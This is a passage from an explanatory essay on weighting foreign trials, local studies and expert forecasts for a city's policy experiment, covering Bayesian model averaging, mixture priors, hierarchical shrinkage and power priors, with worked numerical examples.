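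Pritchett then compared test scores in private and public schools in 32 countries. The local estimate is each country's score gap after adjustment for family background. It still includes some selection bias, because private pupils may differ in ways that nobody recorded. Pritchett corrected further for these unrecorded differences and treated the result as the true effect. Using the average of these true effects to predict every country gave a typical error of 0.234 standard deviations, compared with 0.171 for the uncorrected local estimates. The best mixture of the two put less than 40 percent of the weight on the cross-country average. Subtracting the average selection bias, about 0.14, from every local estimate reduced the error to 0.098.

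The conviction ν should be at most about 18 (1/0.234²) for the outside average, about half that for a single foreign trial, and about 104 for the corrected local study.

I would not use these numbers in another problem, because Pritchett built his true effects from the local estimates. Any selection bias his correction missed in Morocco, for example, is counted as a real Moroccan effect. This makes the local estimate look too accurate and can make the countries look too different. The correction of 0.14 also comes from all 32 countries. A city with one local study would have to use a correction estimated elsewhere, and selection bias may transfer no better than effects do.

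Researchers who compare one trial's estimate with another's count the sampling error of both as a difference between contexts. Meager finds that the real differences in microcredit effects are smaller than Pritchett and Sandefur thought, which also weakens their case against foreign trials in one of their main examples.

Pritchett does not propose ignoring rigorous evidence from elsewhere, but he argues against letting it replace all other evidence. A decision-maker who combines sources already agrees with him on that. His more useful finding for her is that a biased local study can deserve more weight than an unbiased foreign one, especially if she can estimate the direction of its bias.

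### Expert forecasts

In the podcast interview *Eva Vivalt's research suggests social science findings don't generalize* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Vivalt said that when she collected researchers' predictions, the average was quite accurate, but individuals were off by a lot. She suggested that researchers could use average forecasts as a benchmark where nobody has run a trial, and to identify where the answer is uncertain enough to need one.

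Averaging forecasts reduces only the errors that experts do not share. Suppose each forecast contains a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.1 and an individual error with a standard deviation of 0.3. One expert's forecast should then get a ν of 1/(0.01 + 0.09), or 10. The average of ten experts' forecasts should get 1/(0.01 + 0.009), or about 53. ν cannot exceed 100, however many experts the city asks. The city could estimate the two kinds of error by asking the same experts to forecast completed trials whose results they have not seen.

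The city should collect the forecasts before showing anyone the foreign trial. Vivalt and Aidan Coville of the World Bank found that policymakers accept good news more readily than bad when they revise their beliefs. In an example Vivalt gave Wiblin and Harris, somebody expects a cash programme to raise enrolment by 3 percentage points. If they see a result of 5, they believe 5, but if they see a result of 1, they settle on about 2. If the two results are equally likely, the average belief rises from 3 to 3.5 although the evidence is balanced. Forecasts made after reading the trial would also reflect its result, so the city would count the same evidence twice.

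### Structured speculation

All these discounts require judgement about which places are comparable. Banerjee, Chassang and Snowberg argue in *Decision Theoretic Approaches to Experiment Design and External Validity* that this is unavoidable, because decisions outside the experiment's setting remain "inherently subjective" even with large samples. They want experimental research to make room for "structured speculation" about other settings.

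Before its experiment, the city could write down which differences from the foreign population it expects to matter, how much it would subtract from the local study's estimate to account for selection, and how wide a spread it allows for each. Boyarsky and colleagues similarly advise researchers to choose their assumptions in advance, add them one at a time, and report the combinations that contradict the data.

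Using a head count amounts to guessing that τ is zero, and almost nothing in Vivalt's or Meager's results supports that value. Writing down an explicit guess for τ does not make it more accurate, but it lets a critic change the value and see whether the decision changes too.

### Equal starting weights

To average several sources, the city also needs a *starting weight* for each, which is the probability it assigns to that source before seeing the new data. With three sources, the obvious default is a third each.

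There is a reasonable case for this default, because the base rates describe typical errors across many programmes, and the city cannot use them to tell which of its three sources is closest to the truth. The starting weights also matter little in a large experiment. Doubling a source's starting weight has the same effect as adding 2 log 2, or about 1.4, to its EV. With ν = 100, a source with a bias of 0.1 has an EV about 8 higher than one with a bias of 0.3, so the city would have to give the worse source about 55 times the starting weight of the better one to cancel the difference.

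The starting weights have more influence in a small experiment, so equal weights are safer than a confident ranking that turns out to be wrong. If the city begins with odds of four to one in favour of the foreign trial, and the new data fit the local study twice as well, the city still favours the foreign trial by two to one.

Equal weights are not neutral, however, because they depend on how the city counts its sources. If it gives seven foreign microcredit trials and one local study equal weights, foreign evidence starts with seven-eighths of the total. If it also enters ten economists separately, they outnumber the eight studies, even if all ten learned what they know from the same trial. The city would do better to divide the weight equally between kinds of evidence first, and then within each kind. In the first example, the local study would then start with one half and each foreign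 trial with one-fourteenth.

The base rates favour some sources over others, such as a panel over one expert or a similar country over a dissimilar one. I think most of this information belongs in ν and the prior mean, because it concerns the likely size of an error. If the city knows its mean outcome without the programme and tries the programme on 25 people, reducing a foreign trial's ν from 5,000 to 18 lowers the trial's share of its own posterior mean from almost all to 42 percent, so the new data can correct that estimate. Changing the starting weight would not change that share. A low starting weight suits a different kind of doubt, such as whether the foreign programme was really the same treatment.

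## Averaging the sources by how well they fit the new data

Once the city has chosen a prior mean, a conviction and a starting weight for each source, it can run its experiment and use the results to update the weights. Finan and Pouzo do this with *Bayesian model averaging*, a standard technique for combining statistical models when nobody knows which one is right. They treat each source as a separate model of the same arm, update each with the new data, and average the updated estimates. A source gets more weight if the new results were more probable under its prior.

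### How the weights work

Suppose one arm has N people whose average outcome is m, and outcomes again have a variance of 1. The city first updates each source separately, which gives each its own posterior mean, (N·m + ν·ζ)/(N + ν).

It then works out how probable the results were under each source. A source gives a range of values for the true mean θ, so the calculation averages the likelihood over that range, using the prior density as the weight. The result is the source's *marginal likelihood*. It simplifies because the squared distances between the outcomes Y and θ split into two parts:

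Σ(Y − θ)² = Σ(Y − m)² + N(m − θ)²

The scatter of the outcomes around their average, Σ(Y − m)², does not depend on θ or on the source, so it contributes the same factor to every marginal likelihood. The comparison therefore depends on the new data only through the sample mean and the number of people.

Under a given source, m can differ from ζ for two reasons. The true mean differs from ζ by a normal error with variance 1/ν, and the sample mean differs from the true mean by a normal error with variance 1/N. The errors are independent, so the variances add. Before the experiment, then, the source implies that m will be normal with mean ζ and variance v = 1/ν + 1/N. The density at the value that actually occurs is

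f = exp(−(m − ζ)²/(2v)) / √(2πv)

Bayes' rule turns these densities into posterior weights. If source s has starting weight π, its posterior weight is

α(s) = π(s)·f(s) / (sum of π·f over all the sources)

Finan and Pouzo use equal starting weights, which cancel. The final estimate is the average of the posterior means, each weighted by its α. The city repeats the calculation for every arm and for every subgroup whose mean it wants to know.

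### The city's weights

The foreign trial has ζ = 1.0 and ν = 100, as before. Suppose that the local study is now larger and more optimistic, with ζ = 1.5 and ν = 100, and that the city replaces the economist with a diffuse source that has ζ = 0 and ν = 1. All three start with equal weights. After 25 people with an average of 1.1, the calculation is:

| Source | v | Gap between m and ζ | f | Weight α | Posterior mean |
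|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign trial | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.61 | 0.74 | 1.02 |
| Local study | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 1.42 |
| Diffuse source | 1.04 | 1.1 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 1.06 |

The combined estimate is 0.74 × 1.02 + 0.16 × 1.42 + 0.10 × 1.06, or about 1.09.

The diffuse source has the largest gap, but that gap is only about one standard deviation of its own prediction (√1.04), while the local study's gap is 1.8 standard deviations. The diffuse source still gets less weight because its prior is so wide that no particular result is very probable under it. A source therefore needs a prediction that is both close and reasonably narrow to get a high weight.

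The combined estimate is very near the sample mean, but this is partly luck, since the foreign trial pulls the estimate down and the local study pulls it up. The more important improvement is in the stated uncertainty. When the city used the foreign trial alone, the posterior standard deviation was 0.09 whether or not the trial's result applied to the city. The variance of the averaged posterior is the sum of the average variance within the sources (0.011) and the variance of the posterior means between them (0.022). This gives a standard deviation of 0.18, which now reflects the disagreement between the sources.

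The weights are uncertain in an experiment this small. The sample mean has a standard deviation of 0.2, so it could easily have been 1.3, which would have given the local study a weight of 0.57 and the foreign trial 0.35. The next table shows how the weights change with the number of people when the sample mean moves to 1.05 and stays there.

| People in the arm | Sample mean | Foreign trial | Local study | Diffuse source | Combined estimate |
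|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 1.09 |
| 25 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.006 | 0.08 | 1.03 |
| 400 | 1.05 | 0.93 | 0.0003 | 0.07 | 1.04 |
| No limit | 1.05 | 0.94 | 0.00004 | 0.06 | 1.05 |

With one person in the arm, sampling error is much larger than the difference between the two studies, so their weights are almost equal. Once the arm has 100 people, the local study has almost no influence. In a sequential experiment, the weights can stay almost equal for a long time if the city rarely assigns people to the arm.

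Finan and Pouzo interpret α as the policymaker's subjective probability that a source is the more externally valid one for her experiment. That is reasonable as long as she remembers that the probability is relative to the sources on her list. The weights always add up to one, so a poor source can get nearly all of the weight if the others are worse. If the city had only the local study and a still more optimistic one with ζ = 2.0 and ν = 100, the local study would get a weight of more than 0.99 based on the same 25 people, although its estimate is 0.4 too high by the city's own data.

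### The limit with fixed conviction

In the last row of the table, the foreign trial's weight levels off at 0.94, leaving 0.06 for the diffuse source. This happens because, as N grows with each ν fixed, the sample mean converges to the true mean, 1/N disappears from v, and f becomes the prior's density at the true mean. Apart from a constant, that density is exp(EV/2), where EV is the degree of external validity, so the weights become proportional to exp(EV/2).

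Finan and Pouzo noted in 2022 that the weights need not reach 0 or 1 in this setting, even with infinite data. More data give a more precise estimate of the true mean, but once the mean is known, further data don't help compare the sources. If the true mean is 1.05, for example, no amount of data from the arm can rule out either the foreign trial's prior or the diffuse prior, because both allow that value.

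Bias has much more influence on these final weights than conviction does. For two unbiased sources, the ratio of their weights is the square root of the ratio of their convictions, so a source with 100 times the conviction gets only ten times the weight. Bias enters the weights through an exponential. With ν = 100, a source that is off by 0.1 gets 61 percent of the weight of an unbiased source with the same conviction, and a source that is off by 0.3 gets 1 percent.

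In a very large experiment, a wrong source that keeps some weight hardly affects the estimate, because every source's posterior mean approaches the sample mean. The limit is more useful as a guide to which sources will get the most weight than as a guarantee about the estimate.

### When the sources are as large as the experiment

Finan and Pouzo (2026) let ν grow with N, with ν/N approaching a constant c, because the limit with fixed ν can mislead when earlier studies are as large as the new one. A source with c = 1 is as large as the experiment, and one with c = 2 is twice as large. Although an earlier study's actual size is fixed, letting ν grow is a mathematical device for approximating a problem in which both numbers are large.

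It changes the result because the variance of each source's prediction, 1/ν + 1/N, now shrinks to zero. A fixed bias becomes more and more standard deviations wide, and the biased source loses weight exponentially. Suppose that a biased source and an unbiased one are each as large as the experiment, and that the sample mean equals the true mean. The ratio of the biased source's weight to the unbiased one's is then exp(−N·bias²/4):

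| People in the arm | Bias of 0.1 | Bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 400 | 0.37 | 0.0001 |
| 1,600 | 0.02 | practically 0 |

Although the rate in the theorem is exponential, the method can be slow to discard a slightly biased source in experiments of ordinary size. With 100 people, a source that is off by 0.1 still has more than three-quarters of the weight of a perfect one. This does little harm, since 0.1 is also the standard deviation of the sample mean.

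When several sources are unbiased, the weight stays divided among them. If one is twice as large as the experiment and another half as large, and the sample mean equals the true mean, the exact formula gives the larger source 1.4 times the weight of the smaller. The limit printed in the 2026 paper gives a ratio of 2 because it omits a factor of 1 + c for each source.

Finan and Pouzo compare the method to an *oracle*, an imaginary analyst who already knows which sources are right. Their theorem requires zero bias, which real trials almost never have, but a large trial from a matching population still ends up with more weight than a large mismatched one. Sampling error typically multiplies the matching trial's weight by about 0.6, however large the trial is, while the mismatched trial's weight keeps falling as the trial grows.

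### The diffuse source as a safeguard

Now suppose that all the city's studies are biased. Since the weights must add up to one, the least biased study ends up with nearly all of the weight. If that study is off by 0.3 and is as large as the experiment, its posterior mean is halfway between the study's estimate and the experiment's, so the final estimate approaches a value 0.15 away from the truth. Making both the experiment and the study larger does not remove this error if they stay the same size as each other.

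A diffuse source prevents this. Its ν stays small, so its EV stays where it is while the EV of every biased study falls without limit. Eventually the diffuse source has nearly all the weight, and its posterior mean nearly equals the sample mean. The estimate's error then shrinks at the ordinary rate, in proportion to 1/√N. Finan and Pouzo point out that the experimenter can always add such a source, so the guarantee does not depend on having good evidence.

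They also write that the procedure "never performs worse than using only the new experiment". This is true only of the rate in large samples, and their simulations with 25 people in an arm show a loss. How quickly the safeguard works depends on the size of the bias. In those simulations, a study that was off by one standard deviation and half as large as the arm had an average weight of 0.09 at 25 people and 0.006 at 50. When the biased study was twice as large as the arm, its weight at 25 people was 0.018, because a more precise prediction is easier to refute.

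Smaller biases take more data to detect. Suppose one source is a study that is off by 0.3 and as large as the arm, and the other is diffuse, with ν = 1 and the right mean. If the sample mean equals the truth, the study has 67 percent of the weight at 25 people per arm, 43 percent at 100 and 0.2 percent at 400. The biased study therefore keeps much of its influence in an experiment with 100 people per arm, which is a respectable size in many fields.

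The diffuse source also has a drawback when a study is accurate, because its weight falls only in proportion to 1/√ν as the study grows. In the simulations with an unbiased study half as large as the arm, the study's average weight rose from 0.71 at 25 people to 0.90 at 375, which still left 0.10 on the diffuse source.

A diffuse source can also be too vague to work, because widening a prior too far pushes its density f towards zero for every plausible result. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give the example of a prior with a standard deviation of 10 for a quantity that probably lies between −1 and 1. Widening the standard deviation to 100 barely changes the model's estimate but divides its weight by about ten.

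Statisticians call the result *Lindley's paradox*. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues, 2025) shows an extreme case in a hypothetical clinical trial with 150 patients on treatment and 50 in the control group, which borrows historical control data equivalent to 100 patients. When the diffuse component had a variance of 10¹⁰⁰, the historical data kept all the weight however badly they conflicted with the new controls. If the true control mean was 0.5 or more above the historical one, the trial almost always declared a useless treatment effective.

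For the city, the effect is easiest to see in how far the sample mean must be from the foreign trial's estimate for that trial's weight to fall to one half. Suppose the experiment has 25 people and the foreign trial is averaged only with a diffuse source that has the same centre and the same starting weight.

| ν of the diffuse source | Gap at which the weights are equal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.62 |
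| 0.000001 | 0.92 |

*Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) describes a common default, which is to scale the diffuse source's variance so that it carries as much information as one data point. This is sensible for the city, but the source's mean then matters a little. In the worked example the mean is 0, which is far from any plausible result. Changing it to 1.1 would raise the source's weight from 0.10 to 0.17 but leave the combined estimate at about 1.09.

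Ratta and colleagues prefer to make the diffuse source very wide and give it a larger starting weight to compensate. In their trial, putting equal starting weights on the historical data and a diffuse source with ν = 1 gives the same posterior weights as putting 11 percent on the historical data and the rest on a diffuse source with ν of about 1/64. The centre of the wide source hardly matters. To choose the starting weight, they suggest asking clinicians how large a gap between the new and historical results would leave them evenly divided on whether the historical data are relevant.

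The city can do the same. If officials say 0.4, and the diffuse source has ν = 0.01, the foreign trial should start with a weight of about 10 percent. An official who hears only the 10 percent may think that the city distrusts the trial, but this setting is almost equivalent to equal weights with ν = 1. A starting weight is hard to interpret without the width of the diffuse source. The question about the gap is also easier to answer than a question about probabilities.

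### How much an accurate source helps

The main theorem in the 2026 paper states that an unbiased source multiplies the error of the estimate by 1/(1 + c). The error of one source's posterior mean shows where this comes from:

posterior mean − θ = [N/(N + ν)]·(m − θ) + [ν/(N + ν)]·(ζ − θ)

If ζ equals θ exactly, the last term is zero and the error is the ordinary sampling error, m − θ, multiplied by N/(N + ν), which is 1/(1 + c). With several unbiased sources, the multiplier in the theorem is the weighted average of their individual multipliers. The sources change the multiplier, but the error still falls in proportion to 1/√N, so quadrupling the size of the experiment halves the error with or without them. Finan and Pouzo nevertheless describe the improvement as a faster rate of convergence.

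With a real past trial from an identical population, the last term is not zero. The error of the posterior mean then has variance 1/(N + ν), so the standard error shrinks only by a factor of 1/√(1 + c). The two factors imply different savings in the number of people needed for a given precision:

| Size of source relative to experiment (c) | Error factor, exact prior mean | Error factor, real trial | People needed, exact prior mean | People needed, real trial |
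|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 44% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 11% | 33% |

Finan and Pouzo remark that the number of observations needed falls by the factor 1/(1 + c). This is correct for a real trial from a matching population, although their theorem would imply the square of that factor, since the number of people needed varies with the square of the error. For example, a city that needs 100 people on its own needs only 50 if it has a matching trial of 50.

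These savings assume that the accurate source has all the weight. In the worked example, the foreign trial has a weight of 0.74, and the stated uncertainty is only slightly lower than with the sample alone (0.18 against 0.20). At 100 people, the figures are 0.076 and 0.10. So the city gains less from its evidence early on, when it has few people and would benefit most, because it does not yet know which source to use.

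### Whether this is more than ordinary Bayes

Finan and Pouzo present their method as a departure from the usual Bayesian approach with a single prior. In a footnote to the 2022 version, they write that somebody with a single prior "would have aggregated the different priors using fixed weights", whereas their policymaker lets the weights depend on the data.

Kitagawa objects that the combined prior can itself count as a single prior. Multiplying each of the city's three priors by its starting weight of one third and adding them up gives a probability distribution for θ with three humps, known as a *mixture*. Bayes' rule is then applied once to the whole distribution. Multiplying by the likelihood turns each hump into its own posterior times its density f. After rescaling, the humps have exactly the weights α, and the mean is again 1.09.

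This is therefore ordinary Bayesian updating. Only the starting weights of a mixture are fixed, and the posterior weights change with the data. Finan and Pouzo's contrast applies to someone who updates the three sources and then, unlike a Bayesian with the mixture as her prior, gives each posterior mean a third of the weight regardless of fit. That would produce an estimate of 1.17.

Clinical statisticians already use this device and call it a *robust mixture prior*. It usually combines an informative component, taken from historical data, with a vague one, and Ratta and colleagues give the same formula for its weights. In *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026), the two components stand for competing models, one in which the analyst borrows from the historical controls and one in which she ignores them. The starting weight of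 the vague component measures her scepticism. That paper also widens the informative component when the historical studies disagree, which reduces borrowing before the new data arrive. Conflict with the new data can then reduce it further. The city does much the same if it first lowers ν to allow for differences between settings and then averages.

Finan and Pouzo responded to this criticism in an appendix to the 2024 version of their paper. They accept that the method is related to *hierarchical Bayes*, in which the prior's parameters have their own probability distribution. But they say that the hierarchical estimate would use the starting weights, and that α appears only if the analyst chooses those weights by *empirical Bayes*, which means picking the values that make the observed data most probable.

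The proposition they offer in support is wrong. For weights w, the probability of the data is the sum of w·f over the sources. That sum is linear in the weights, so it is largest when all the weight is on the source with the highest f. In the city's case, the weights α give 0.74 × 1.61 + 0.16 × 0.36 + 0.10 × 0.22, or about 1.27, whereas putting all the weight on the foreign trial gives 1.61. Empirical Bayes would therefore select the foreign trial alone and estimate 1.02. The connection they want does exist, but it is simpler than their proof, because ordinary hierarchical Bayes with equal starting weights gives α directly.

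This mistake doesn't affect the method, which never relies on the proposition. One advantage of using an ordinary Bayesian procedure is that the city ends up with the same weights whether it updates them after every wave or once at the end, provided it uses the same data.

Finan and Pouzo have another reason for keeping the sources separate. They think "model uncertainty" better describes a policymaker who cannot merge her sources in advance. It also allows for a policymaker who dislikes that uncertainty and wants protection against the least favourable source. The equivalence with hierarchical Bayes does not hold for her. They add that such caution should reflect what she learns. If she starts with three sources and the data clearly refute one, continuing to guard against all three would be too pessimistic.

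Kitagawa concludes from the equivalence that a policymaker with what amounts to a single prior could look for the assignment rule that maximises her expected outcomes under that prior, instead of applying a rule of thumb to her beliefs. Finan and Pouzo deliberately avoid this approach because the maximising rule may explore too little. They disagree about how to assign treatments, but the averaging works the same way under either approach.

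The mixture prior already existed, so what the method adds is mostly an analysis of the averaging. The EV formula, the results for sources as large as the experiment, and the extension to sequential trials help the city understand how the weights will behave.

### Several sources can be right

Yao and colleagues say that Bayesian model averaging is appropriate when one of the listed models is true and the analyst does not know which. In the city's problem, this means θ came from one of the three priors. The method does not allow for the possibility that two sources are both right and each adds something to the other.

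Suppose the city finds a second foreign trial, also with ζ = 1.0 and ν = 100. Each foreign trial has a posterior mean of 1.02 and a posterior precision of 125, from the 25 people in the new data plus 100 in the trial. If the city has no other sources, averaging these two identical posteriors gives the same posterior, so the precision remains 125. Pooling the trials would count all 200 of their participants, giving a precision of 225 and an estimate of 1.01. Averaging counts two agreeing trials as 100 people, and would do the same for ten. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) identifies this as a general limit of averaging methods, which fit each model separately and do not pool information between the fits.

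Agreement between the two foreign trials still has some effect when there are competing sources. If the local study and the diffuse source are included again, and all four sources start with equal weight, the foreign trials get a combined weight of 0.85, compared with 0.74 when there is only one foreign trial. The city becomes more confident that the foreign evidence is relevant, but no more precise about what it implies.

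How serious this is depends on why the trials agree. If both took place in the same foreign country, they share whatever makes that country different from the city, and doubling the number of people studied there does not reduce that difference. Counting them as 100 may then be closer to the truth than counting them as 200. But if they took place in two countries that differ from the city in unrelated ways, their errors will partly cancel, and the method wastes information. The city should worry about this second case, because a careful search for evidence would aim to collect trials like these.

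The city can partly fix the problem by combining such trials before averaging, entering one source with ζ = 1.0 and ν = 200 instead of two with ν = 100 each. The new data are unlikely to show whether this was right. With 25 people and a sample mean of 1.1, f is 1.68 for the pooled source and 1.61 for a single trial, and this difference is far too small to justify either choice. The city has to decide based on what it knows about the two countries. Other methods pool sources partially or average over the possible subsets of sources that transfer.

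The method can also fail to combine sources that are wrong in opposite directions. In a simulation by Yao and colleagues, the outcomes had a true mean of 3.4, and the eight candidate models had fixed means of 1 through 8. As the data accumulated, model averaging put all its weight on the model with a mean of 3, although a combination of 3 and 4 would have predicted better. The problem is milder for the city's sources because each one's posterior mean moves towards the data, but it still occurs when the sources are as large as the experiment and none of them is diffuse.

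Yao and colleagues recommend *stacking*. The analyst leaves out one observation at a time, predicts it from the rest under each model, and then chooses the model weights that give the best combined predictions overall. In their example, stacking predicted better than model averaging except in very small samples. They also found it unstable when there were few data, which is a serious drawback for a city with 25 people per arm.

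Stacking is also safer when the same evidence appears on the list twice. Suppose the local study exists as a working paper and as a ministry report, and the city enters both without noticing that they describe the same families. If all entries start with equal weight, the study's total weight rises from 0.16 to 0.28, and the combined estimate rises from 1.09 to 1.14. Ten copies would raise the estimate to 1.29 without any new evidence. Under stacking, the combined prediction stays the same because a copy adds nothing that the original could not contribute.

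Within model averaging, the remedy is to split one starting weight among the copies. Yao and colleagues mention *dilution priors*, which apply the same idea to models that are similar but not identical. The city would have to judge how much two sources overlap, because the weight formula treats a copy the same as an independent study with the same ζ and ν.

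## Partial pooling and discounting of past evidence

Bayesian model averaging assumes that one source on the list is right, while other methods assume that most past evidence transfers partly.

### Shrinkage towards a common mean

In a hierarchical model, like Meager's for microcredit, the true means in different places come from one distribution. Call its centre μ and its standard deviation τ. Suppose for the moment that the city knows both numbers. Before a trial in some site, its belief about the true mean there has mean μ and precision 1/τ². A trial with average y and standard error e adds information with precision 1/e². Weighting each by its precision gives

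posterior mean = B·μ + (1 − B)·y, where B = e²/(e² + τ²)

B is the *shrinkage factor*, the share of the distance between y and μ that the analysis removes. If all sites are identical, τ is zero, B is 1, and the estimate for every site is the common mean μ. If sites differ far more than sampling error can explain, B is near zero and each site's estimate stays close to its own result y. Values of B between 0 and 1 give *partial pooling*. B is the same ratio as w, sampling error's share of the variation between past results.

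In practice the city must estimate μ and τ. Suppose it has three foreign trials of the programme, each with 100 people in the arm, and their averages are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.4. These averages have a mean of 1.1 and a variance of 0.07. Sampling error accounts for 0.01 of that variance, which leaves 0.06 for τ², so τ is about 0.24. B is then one-seventh, and the third site's estimate shrinks from 1.4 to 1.36.

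The city's true mean is a fourth draw, so it differs from μ by an error with variance 0.06. The estimate of μ has its own error, with variance 0.07/3, or 0.023. These variances sum to 0.083, so the three trials together form a source with ζ = 1.1 and ν = 12. The 300 people in the trials abroad therefore count as much as 12 people in the city. If the city now tries the programme on 25 people and their average is 1.3, its estimate is (32.5 + 13.2)/37 = 1.24. Pooling everyone as one sample would give 1.12.

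More trials raise ν, but only up to 1/τ², which is 17 here. One trial gives 7.7, three give 12, and ten give 15. Adding more people in the same places hardly helps, since tripling the size of each of the three trials raises ν only from 12 to 12.3.

### Sites that do not belong together

The model assumes that the sites are *exchangeable*. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), applies the term to groups of patients, whose values are exchangeable if seeing them without their labels would not help anyone guess the labels. Similarly, a city official who saw the four sites' true means in random order could do no better than chance at picking out her own city's. The sites may differ greatly, as long as nothing known in advance indicates which have higher means.

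An official who expects less from the programme because her city already has a safety net does not believe that the city's effect is exchangeable with the foreign ones. The FDA suggests modelling the known causes of different effects and treating only the remaining differences as exchangeable. If she expects the city's mean to be 0.2 lower than the foreign means, the prior mean falls from 1.1 to 0.9 and the final estimate from 1.24 to 1.17.

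Partial pooling also causes problems when the sites form two groups. Viele (2026), in *The Revised FDA Draft Guidance on Master Protocols*, discusses this for *basket trials*, which test one drug in several diseases. He writes that a hierarchical model is riskiest when the drug works well in several of the diseases and not at all in several others, because the model pulls all the estimates towards the middle.

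For example, four sites might have 25 people each, with averages of 0.9, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.3 that happen to equal the true means. The variance of the averages is 0.053, of which sampling error accounts for 0.04, so B is 0.75. The shrunken estimates are 1.05 for the first two sites and 1.15 for the others. If the mean without the programme is 1.0 everywhere, these estimates favour the programme in all four sites, although it does harm in the first two. Clustering models can reduce this error, but Viele warns that they may gain little over the standard model in small samples, because the clusters have to be estimated.

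### Estimating the spread from a few sites

Three trials are too few to estimate τ precisely. In the example above, a 95 percent confidence interval for τ runs from 0.09 to 1.7. The corresponding values of ν run from 65 down to 0.3, so the city cannot tell from these trials whether to give them more weight than its own 25 people or almost none.

The estimate of τ can also be zero, which happens whenever the trials differ by no more than expected from sampling error. If τ is really 0.24, three trials of this size will produce a zero estimate about 13 percent of the time, and if it is 0.1, about 39 percent of the time. The analysis then enters the foreign trials with ν = 300 and gives the city's own sample 8 percent of the weight. Finding no detectable variation among three sites does not show that there is none.

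Putting a prior on τ avoids this. Suppose the city considers values of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 equally likely, based on experience with other programmes. After the three foreign results, their probabilities are 0.16, 0.54 and 0.30. Averaging the variance over these values gives a ν of about 7 instead of 12. Base rates on how much programmes vary between places are most useful here, since they come from many more sites than the city could find for any single programme.

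### Designing the next trial from earlier ones

The calculation with three trials was an example of empirical Bayes because it estimated the prior from past studies and then treated it as known. You's method uses such a prior before the experiment begins to decide how many people in each group should get the treatment. One application was the design for Project STAR, the trial of small classes. Another uses results from an online database of cancer trials to plan a new immunotherapy trial. The main difficulty there was that the earlier trials measured different effects and defined their subgroups differently.

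The prior can change which design is best when an experiment estimates several effects, but not when it estimates a single effect and the outcomes are normal. Suppose an experimenter divides 200 people between two groups and treats half of each group, so that an effect estimated from n people has variance 4/n. Past studies give a prior precision of 5 for the effect in the first group and 15 for the effect in the second. The total expected squared error is lowest when both effects have the same posterior precision, which requires 120 people in the first group and 80 in the second.

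The city does not know these precisions exactly. In a two-group problem of this kind, You proves that the estimated prior does at least as well as an equal split if it is right about which group is more uncertain and overstates the gap in precision by no more than a factor of two. In the example the true gap is 10. An estimate of 20 would give a split of 140 and 60, which is exactly as good as the equal split of 100 and 100.

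The choice of split matters little here, however. Without any prior evidence, the total expected squared error is 0.080. Using the prior in the analysis reduces it to 0.058 with an equal split and 0.057 with the best split, so nearly all the benefit comes from using past evidence in the estimate. The split matters more when the aim is to help participants or to choose a policy, as the very different shares in the STAR example showed.

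You's paper also bounds the loss from designing with an estimated prior instead of the true one. Under a normal model, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of past studies, or 1/n under stronger conditions. A more flexible estimator allows the distribution of effects to have several peaks, which would suit the two-cluster case, but its bound shrinks somewhat more slowly. Neither bound is very reassuring with only three past trials.

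### Choosing where to experiment

A standard hierarchical model treats every pair of sites as equally similar. In *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption to choose where to run new trials. They apply their method to a programme that helps migrant workers send money home by mobile phone. In an earlier trial in one migration corridor in Bangladesh (a pair of districts, one where the migrants come from and one where they work), the programme increased remittances and reduced rural poverty. The planner can experiment in only a few of the hundreds of corridors in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan, but must then recommend for or against the programme in every corridor.

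They link the corridors in two ways. A *smoothing prior* gives similar expected effects to corridors with similar characteristics, such as distance and household income, but the result can depend heavily on which characteristics the analyst includes. A *structural prior* uses an economic model of how migrants decide what to send home, fitted to the Bangladeshi trial, to predict the effect elsewhere. It draws on much more detailed data but fails if the model is wrong, so a hybrid prior mixes the two.

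Under such priors, the best sites tend to be typical ones. Suppose three sites lie in a row, and the correlation between effects is 0.8 for neighbouring sites and 0.64 for the two end sites. A very large trial in the middle site removes all the uncertainty there and 64 percent of the variance at each end, or 76 percent of the total variance. The same trial at one end removes 68 percent of the total. Gechter and colleagues maximise welfare instead of minimising variance, but they also find that the best corridors lie near the centre of the range of characteristics. The welfare gains come from places where the value of the programme is most uncertain.

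In their calculations, running a trial in one randomly chosen corridor and then making the same recommendation everywhere brought almost no benefit. Trials in the corridors with the highest predicted effects did substantial harm when the planner naively extrapolated the results. A later summary by Gechter and colleagues describes the expected losses from unrepresentative evidence as large. These gains and losses are simulated and depend on the same priors used to select the sites. Still, they give the city reason to doubt a foreign trial whose organisers chose the most promising location, and to avoid running its own pilot only in the neighbourhood where success seems most likely.

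### Discounting in clinical trials

Medical statisticians often have one historical trial, or a few, and want to borrow from them without letting them dominate. The simplest device is the *power prior*, which raises the likelihood of the past data to a power a between 0 and 1:

prior for θ ∝ (initial prior) × (likelihood of past data)^a

For normal outcomes, a multiplies the exponent, so a past trial with n people gets a conviction of ν = a·n. For yes-or-no outcomes, a multiplies the counts. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) describes such prior information as pseudo-counts, whose total is the prior's *effective sample size*. If 60 of 100 foreign families enrolled and a is 0.1, the trial adds 6 families that enrolled and 4 that did not to the city's sample. If 20 of 25 families in the city enrolled, the estimated enrollment rate is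 26/35, or 74 percent.

The right power depends on the size of the trial, so it can't be fixed. If sites differ with τ² = 0.06, a trial with 100 people should have a ν of 7.7, which requires a power of 0.08. A trial with 1,000 people should have a ν of 8.3, which requires a power of 0.008. The common intuition that outside patients should count "half" therefore gives large trials far too much weight, because it halves the number of people without accounting for differences between sites.

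*Commensurate priors* model that difference directly. The current mean θ is normal around the past mean θ₀:

θ ~ Normal(θ₀, s²), with a prior on s

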